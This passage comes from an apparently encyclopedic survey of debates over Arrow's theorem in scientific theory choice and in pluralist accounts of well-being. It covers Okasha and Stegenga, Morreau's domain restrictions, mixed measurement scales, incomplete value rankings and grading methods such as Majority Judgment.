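Stegenga (2015), in an article also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objected that scientists rarely have this much information. Counting parameters works for statistical models but not for most theories. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Stegenga argued that most criteria only rank most theories, and that scientists cannot compare how much support different criteria give.

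Stegenga argues that the Bayesian example does not help with this, because it does not include Kuhn's criteria. If simplicity and scope help to determine a theory's prior, some rule must convert them into a probability, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. If priors and likelihoods are meant to replace Kuhn's criteria, the example no longer concerns the problem Kuhn raised.

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) saw little real disagreement with Stegenga. He had claimed only that the escape works in some cases, and had used the Bayesian rule as an illustration, without endorsing it. He also corrected Stegenga's claim that criteria must share a scale to be compared, since separate ratio scales with non-negative scores are enough. This is a fair defense of the example, but it does not answer Stegenga's point about priors. If a scientist can only rank theories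 by simplicity and scope, calling the combined result a prior adds no information.

Another of Stegenga's objections is weaker. He called the use of squared distances a convention, since one could just as well use fourth powers. The choice can change even the ranking by fit. If one hypothesis misses a single measurement by 3 units and another misses three measurements by 2 units each, the first fits better by squares (9 against 12) and the second by fourth powers (48 against 81). But this would be a problem for Arrow's rules as well. As Okasha replied, choosing a measure is a separate question from which changes of scale preserve its information.

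### Morreau and the range of possible profiles

Morreau thought that Arrow's impossibility does not arise in theory choice, because simplicity, like honesty in Hurley's argument, can rank the same theories in only one way. The ranking by fit can vary, since other data could have favored a different theory. A rule for choosing theories therefore has to handle many rankings by fit but only one by simplicity.

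To show how far this restricts the domain, Morreau built a small model in which a theory is the set of possible worlds it allows. Data are also sets of worlds, and a theory fits the data better the closer its nearest world is to them. He considered the seven theories that can be formed from three worlds, and data drawn from nine worlds, which gives 2⁹ − 1, or 511, possible sets of data. Each set produces one ranking by fit, while the ranking by simplicity never changes, so there are at most 511 profiles. Seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings, so an unrestricted domain with two criteria would contain 47,293 × 47,293, or 2,236,627,849, profiles.

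Even rankings by fit can't vary as freely as Arrow's condition assumes. A theory that allows only world u can never fit better than one that allows both u and v, because the second theory allows every world that the first does. Similarly, every straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best straight line can never fit the data better than the best parabola.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, defends an unrestricted domain on the practical ground that the same rule should work for different scientists, theories and criteria. Even if simplicity allows only one ranking of any given set of theories, its rankings will differ from set to set.

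Morreau had already shown that variety of this kind can bring back an impossibility. He calls a domain rich if it contains every pattern in which the criteria could rank three theories, though not necessarily the same three theories each time. He constructed one with twelve theories in four groups of three. In the first group, all three theories are equally simple. In the second, two tie as the simplest. In the third, one is simplest and the other two tie. In the fourth, all three differ in simplicity. For each group, thirteen sets of data produce all thirteen possible rankings by fit. The resulting 52 profiles make the domain rich.

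Morreau proved that if the domain is rich and there are finitely many criteria, no rule satisfies weak Pareto, non-dictatorship, and neutrality both within and between profiles. He left open whether real scientific theories form rich domains. Neutrality is also as doubtful here as it was for the three jobs, and Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics.

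In his 2015 reply, Okasha largely accepted that simplicity is fixed, though he thought it hard to say how much a theory can change and remain the same theory. He admitted overlooking the point when he defended unrestricted domain. But the Bayesian example was unaffected, because people can assign different priors and different data can change the likelihoods. Restricting the domain also does not necessarily avoid Arrow's result, which holds on many smaller domains too. Nobody in the debate had shown that fixing one criterion's ranking was enough to avoid it.

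Drawing on a 2006 theorem by Toyotaka Sakai and Masaki Shimoji, Nguyen (2019) explains in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* that a fixed ranking by one criterion is enough to make Arrow's other conditions consistent. Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories in the order a, b, c. A rule could put a first whatever the data, and rank b and c by fit. This rule always produces an ordering and satisfies weak Pareto and independence. Simplicity is not a dictator, because c can beat b, and neither is fit, because it never affects the position of a.

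A scientist should not want this rule, since a stays on top however badly it fits the data. Nguyen proved that every rule that escapes in this way has a similar defect: among any three theories, either the fixed criterion settles at least one pair regardless of the other criteria, or some other criterion settles all three pairs. If a rule uses only rankings, independence forces it to resolve a conflict between simplicity and fit over a given pair the same way every time, whether the more complex theory fits slightly better or far better. A rule that uses scores can let simplicity outweigh a small difference in fit but not a large one.

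## 2014–2026: Well-being, mixed scales and graded criteria

A rule can use scores only for criteria that have them, and some of the goods in a person's life may have scores while others do not. Pluralists about well-being hold that a life goes well through several distinct goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and love, so they have to combine these goods to judge which of two lives is better overall. Hedonists don't have to do this, because they hold that only pleasure counts.

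Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give an example of three goods that might have different types of scale. Pleasure might have a ratio scale, so that one life can contain twice as much of it as another. Preference satisfaction might have only an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one. Each of these classifications is disputable, but there is no obvious reason why all three goods should have the same type of scale.

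One remedy is to treat every good as ordinal, but this discards what we know about amounts of pleasure and makes Arrow's theorem apply again. Another is to give beauty a richer scale than it has, for instance by using Borda scores. These scores are somewhat arbitrary, and they again make the comparison of two lives depend on which other lives are being ranked.

### A theorem for mixed scales

In 1996, the social choice theorist Anna Khmelnitskaya began publishing on a similar problem, in which different groups of people in a society have different types of welfare scale. Weymark and Khmelnitskaya (2000), in *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales*, proved an impossibility result for ordinal and interval scales. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* also covers ratio scales. Hedden and Nebel consider criteria instead of people.

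In their version, the criteria fall into two or more groups. Scores may be comparable within a group, as those for the pleasures of food and music might be, but not between groups. The rule must return an ordering for every possible assignment of scores, satisfy weak Pareto, and compare two lives by their own scores alone. A permitted change of scale in one group must not affect the overall ranking, even if the other groups' scales stay the same. Finally, the rule must be continuous, meaning that if one life is better than another, it must remain better after any sufficiently small change in either life's scores.

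Under these conditions, one group of criteria alone determines the entire ranking. The reason is easiest to see when the only criteria are pleasure and beauty and every life contains some pleasure.

Suppose life x has twice as much pleasure as life y, and y has more beauty. Because beauty is measured only on an ordinal scale, beauty scores of 1 for x and 2 for y carry the same information as 1 and 1.001. The overall ranking must therefore be the same however small the gap between the beauty scores.

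If y is at least as good as x, it remains so as the gap in beauty shrinks and, by continuity, when the gap disappears. The two lives are then equally beautiful, and x is no better despite having twice as much pleasure. Since the ranking doesn't depend on the unit of pleasure, doubling adds nothing from any other starting point either. Repeated doublings can reach any amount, so pleasure adds nothing to how good a life is.

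The same reasoning applies if x has 1 percent more pleasure instead of twice as much. Pleasure can therefore count only if the life with more of it is always better, however small the difference in pleasure and whatever the difference in beauty. But then, by continuity, x is still at least as good as y when the difference in pleasure shrinks to zero, even though y has more beauty, so beauty doesn't count.

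The same argument would work with preference satisfaction in place of beauty, because changing the unit and the zero of an interval scale can also turn scores of 1 and 2 into 1 and 1.001. Multiplying the scores would help only if all the goods had ratio scales and no life could have a negative score, but a life can contain pain, which could make a score negative.

Under Arrow's theorem, other criteria can still break ties in the dictatorial criterion, but adding continuity rules this out. If pleasure is the deciding criterion, two lives with equal pleasure are then equally good whatever else they contain, so the pluralist has to rank lives as a hedonist would. Arrow's theorem also leaves open the possibility of comparing scores across criteria, which Hedden and Nebel think is much less promising for goods of different kinds than for different people's welfare. Two people's welfare is at least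 the same sort of thing, but asking whether someone has more knowledge than pleasure seems nonsensical to them.

### Giving up continuity

Without continuity, an agent can put the goods in a strict order of priority. Hedden and Nebel also describe a rule that gives no group of criteria priority over the others. Suppose one group is ordinal with comparable levels, and another has interval scales with comparable differences. The rule first compares the lowest ordinal scores. If those are equal, it compares the sums in the interval group, then the second-lowest ordinal scores, and so on. Neither group is a dictator, even in Arrow's weaker sense, but any fall in the lowest ordinal score outweighs any gain elsewhere.

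Every rule of this kind has a similar defect. Suppose the agent accepts the remaining conditions and also strong Pareto, which makes an option better overall if it is better on one criterion and no worse on any other. If a life scoring 1 on pleasure and −1 on preference satisfaction is better than a life scoring zero on both, so is a life scoring 0.001 and −1,000,000. These comparisons depend only on which scores are positive and which are negative, and the position of zero on an interval scale is arbitrary. A pluralist may well accept a strict priority between some goods, but this is a lot to accept in order to keep the remaining conditions.

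### Letting more than the scores matter

A pluralist could instead deny that scores alone determine how good a life is. For example, the same amount of pleasure might add less to a life if it is pleasure in someone else's suffering.

In Hurley's illustrative political theory, the best state of affairs has the greatest total welfare, unless maximizing welfare would leave someone below a minimum level of resources or a disabled person below a minimum level of welfare. In those cases, equality counts for more. Hedden and Nebel reply that the number of people below the minimum is just another criterion. They respond similarly to Morreau's suggestion about physics and ecology. If simplicity matters more in one field than in the other, they expect a more fundamental virtue to explain why.

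This reply is hard to refute, because one can always propose another criterion when a counterexample turns up. It also has a drawback, which Hedden and Nebel acknowledge. Fixing everyone's welfare also fixes the number of people below the minimum, so the scores can no longer vary independently. Some of the profiles the theorem needs may then be unavailable, though the theorem can also hold on restricted domains.

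Hurley's main objection is that values can rank the same options in only one way. This does not by itself avoid the theorem, because the same facts about several lives correspond to infinitely many numerical profiles, one for each permitted choice of scales. Khmelnitskaya's result still applies if the lives are varied enough to supply every combination of scores and the ranking depends on scores alone. This second requirement is much weaker than the neutrality condition that caused trouble in the choice of jobs. It allows a $50,000 difference in pay to count for more than a $5,000 one, until the condition about changes of scale is added.

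### Real changes and changes of scale

Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the condition about changes of scale, usually called invariance. The formal condition requires more than the undeniable point that changing the unit of pleasure makes no life better or worse. Morreau and Weymark (2016) showed this with an example about two people in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*.

| Situation | Policy x | Policy y |
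|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 70 | 50, 50 |
| Everyone half as well off, same unit | 20, 35 | 25, 25 |
| Everyone half as well off, unit also halved | 40, 70 | 50, 50 |

Suppose a society favors the larger total of well-being unless someone falls below a threshold of, say, 30 in the original unit, in which case it favors the person who is worse off. It picks x in the original situation and y once everyone is half as well off. Halving the unit should not change the second choice, but it doubles the scores, returning them to their original values. Independence requires the same choice for the same scores, so the society must now pick x. Its policy is intelligible, but Sen's framework excludes it because the scores alone don't show whether well-being or the unit has changed. Sen had noticed this ambiguity in 1977.

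Morreau and Weymark's solution is to record the scale along with the scores. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, instead lets the rule take the amounts themselves, such as 5 kilograms rather than the number 5. Changing from kilograms to pounds then doesn't change the rule's input, so no special condition is needed to keep the ranking the same.

In this framework, invariance becomes a claim about real differences. It requires that if x is better than y, x must also be better when both lives contain twice as much pleasure. The argument about pleasure and beauty relied on a similar step, shrinking the gap in beauty. If degrees of beauty are real, this step replaces y with lives that are less and less beautiful, though still more beautiful than x, rather than just rewriting the same information. A pluralist can reasonably say that x is worse than y but better than some of these replacements.

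Hedden and Nebel illustrate this freedom with a rule that takes a fixed amount of pleasure and a fixed difference in preference satisfaction as benchmarks, and assigns a number to every degree of beauty. Suppose the benchmark for pleasure is the amount a particular good dinner gave. If x has six dinners' worth more pleasure than y, while y is ahead by four benchmark differences in preference satisfaction and by one point for beauty, x wins by 6 to 5. Measuring pleasure in other units doesn't change the result, because the benchmark's number changes too. But halving the pleasure in both lives reduces x's advantage to three dinners, and y wins by 5 to 3.

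The rule satisfies all the other conditions, including continuity, and no good is a dictator. The agent has to decide how much a dinner's pleasure and some degree of beauty each add to the total, but doesn't have to think that one is greater than the other. The rule assumes that amounts of pleasure and degrees of beauty exist apart from the numbers that represent them, and that a rule may give special treatment to some of these amounts and degrees.

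That second assumption is open to question. On an ordinal scale, any numbering that preserves the order represents beauty equally well, but different numberings can give different overall rankings. Hedden and Nebel offer the rule only to show what is possible, and they welcome the large range of available rules, since different concepts may need different rules. An agent choosing between lives still needs a reason to pick one benchmark over another.

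Nebel considers why someone might still keep invariance. One reason is that a ranking that depended on absolute amounts of pleasure might be impossible to know. If every life contained twice as much pleasure as we think, and so did the good dinner, all the ratios would be the same and nobody could tell.

A more radical defense is that only comparisons between amounts are real, so doubling all pleasure everywhere would change nothing. This view also makes independence harder to accept. If an amount of pleasure consists only in how it compares with other amounts, the pleasure in third lives might be relevant to comparing x with y, which independence rules out. A defender could also say that rules satisfying invariance are simpler, and Nebel agrees that this counts in their favor. But these claims about value and measurement are disputable, and much less secure than the claim that weight can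 be measured equally well in pounds or kilograms.

### Values that leave options unranked

All these results assume that each criterion ranks every pair of options, but some values may not. *Plural identities and preference formation* allows each of a person's values to leave some pairs unranked and examines whether the person can still form a transitive overall preference, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

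Binder's first theorem has two main conditions. First, for every pair of options, some value must decide the preference when all the others leave the pair unranked. Second, an option that is preferred to another must stay preferred if no value stops favoring it or starts favoring the other. If there are at least two values and at least three options, and the values can rank the options in any way, then one value determines the whole preference. The person always follows that value's strict rankings and has no preference where it leaves a pair unranked, even if every other value favors the same option.

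One might want to share this power more equally, by letting any value settle a pair when the others leave it unranked. That leads to cycles. Suppose someone is choosing among four ways to spend a year:

- In x, they spend a lot of time with Ana and learn a little Greek.
- In y, they spend a little time with Ana and learn a lot of physics.
- In z, they spend a lot of time with Ben and learn a little physics.
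- In w, they spend a little time with Ben and learn a lot of Greek.

Friendship ranks x above y and z above w, but this person cannot compare time with Ana to time with Ben. Knowledge ranks y above z and w above x, but they cannot compare physics with Greek. Each of these four comparisons has one value in favor and none against, so x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x. Binder proved that this can happen with as few as two values and four options. Allowing gaps in each value's ranking has made cycles harder to avoid, since this one arises although the two values do not rank any pair in opposite orders.

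Binder removes the impossibility by restricting how the values can fit together. For any three options x, y and z, if x ranks above y on some value, and y ranks above z on the same or another value, then x must rank above z on at least one value. The four years violate this condition because x does not rank above z on either friendship or knowledge.

Under this restriction, the person can prefer one option to another whenever some value favors it and none opposes it. If x beats y and y beats z in this way, some value must rank x above z. No value can rank z above x, because that ranking and the ranking of x above y would together require some value to rank z above y, and none does. The preference is therefore transitive, and no single value dictates it.

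This restriction allows criteria to conflict. May's three partners satisfy it, since in every pair each partner is better than the other on at least one criterion. But someone who followed this rule would have no preference among the three, much like the cautious chooser described earlier.

### Shared grades

People often judge options in words such as "good" or "bad", which contain more information than a ranking but less than a measurement. May described the partners in similar terms, and we can put those descriptions on one scale by treating "very intelligent", "very good looking" and "rich" as "very good", and "plain" and "poor" as the lowest grade.

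| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very good | poor | good |
| y | good | very good | poor |
| z | fair | good | very good |

In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) proposed adding up such grades for scientific theories. With 3 points for very good, 2 for good, 1 for fair and 0 for poor, z gets 6 points and the other two get 5 each. The totals replace the majority cycle with an ordering. Independence holds in Sen's sense, because a partner's grades do not depend on who else is available.

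Boyer-Kassem objects that the points have only a stipulated meaning if the grades are only ordinal, and recommends Majority Judgment. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this method for ranking wines and political candidates. It ranks options by their median grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median. All three partners have a median of good and a highest grade of very good, so partner z wins because z's lowest grade is fair and the others' is poor.

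Ranking theories by median grade and ranking them by total points can give different results. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades Ptolemy's theory good for accuracy, good for consistency and fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory good, bad and very good on the same criteria. Both theories have a median grade of good. Ptolemy's theory wins the tie because its other grades are closer together, although doubling the weight of simplicity would make Copernicus's theory the winner. If very good, good, fair and bad were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the theories would tie at 8. Raising very good to 6 points would put Copernicus's theory ahead by 10 to 8, even though the order of the grades would not change.

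Boyer-Kassem adapts a result by Balinski and Laraki to show that infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. A further condition limits the effect of errors by requiring that exaggerated grades on a criterion that already favors the losing theory do not help that theory. No rule can satisfy this condition in every case, but Majority Judgment is the only one that satisfies it when the criteria are polarized, meaning that the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other. This narrows the choice of rule more than Okasha's approach did, but the agent must still choose the weights and assign the grades.

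Grading does require comparability across criteria. Suppose May's chooser becomes stricter about looks, so that "very good looking" now earns only good, "good looking" earns fair, and "plain" still earns poor. The partners' ranking by looks and their grades for intelligence and wealth are unchanged, but z's median grade falls from good to fair, and x wins. If each criterion's grades could change separately without losing information, as they can on separate ordinal scales, this result would be meaningless. The method works only if a "good" for looks matches a "good" for wealth.

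Gaertner and Wüthrich accept this, writing that "sufficient means sufficient" whatever the criterion. The standards for reaching a grade can differ between criteria. High accuracy might mean that a prediction is correct to a certain number of decimal places, while high simplicity might mean that the theory's main equation has a neat solution. Gaertner and Wüthrich think scientists can match such standards by asking what a particular research project needs.

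Even the number of grades can change the result. In their example, Anna and Peter both rank one theory ahead on one criterion and its rival ahead on the other two. Anna uses three grades and gives the first theory 3, 1 and 1 and the rival 1, 2 and 2, so they tie at 5. Peter uses only two grades and gives the first theory 2, 1 and 1 and the rival 1, 2 and 2, so the rival wins by 5 to 4.

Shared grades thus avoid both Arrow's theorem and Khmelnitskaya's by supplying the comparisons that those theorems exclude. These comparisons are easier to understand than the question of whether someone has more knowledge than pleasure. We can call a person both very tall and very rich without comparing height with money, because we compare each with what is usual among people. But the grades then depend on the comparison group, so a partner who is rich in one city may be only well off in another. Saying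 that being unusually rich should count as much as being unusually tall also requires a further assumption.

Balinski and Laraki claim that people who grade together come to share an understanding of their grades. Morreau and Weymark find this plausible but point out that Balinski and Laraki's formal theory leaves out what the grades mean. A single agent who grades a life as good for pleasure and good for beauty has to decide what each "good" requires, because criteria, unlike people, cannot come to share an understanding. A research project may help to set the standards for accuracy and simplicity, but it is less clear what could set them for the goods of a whole life.
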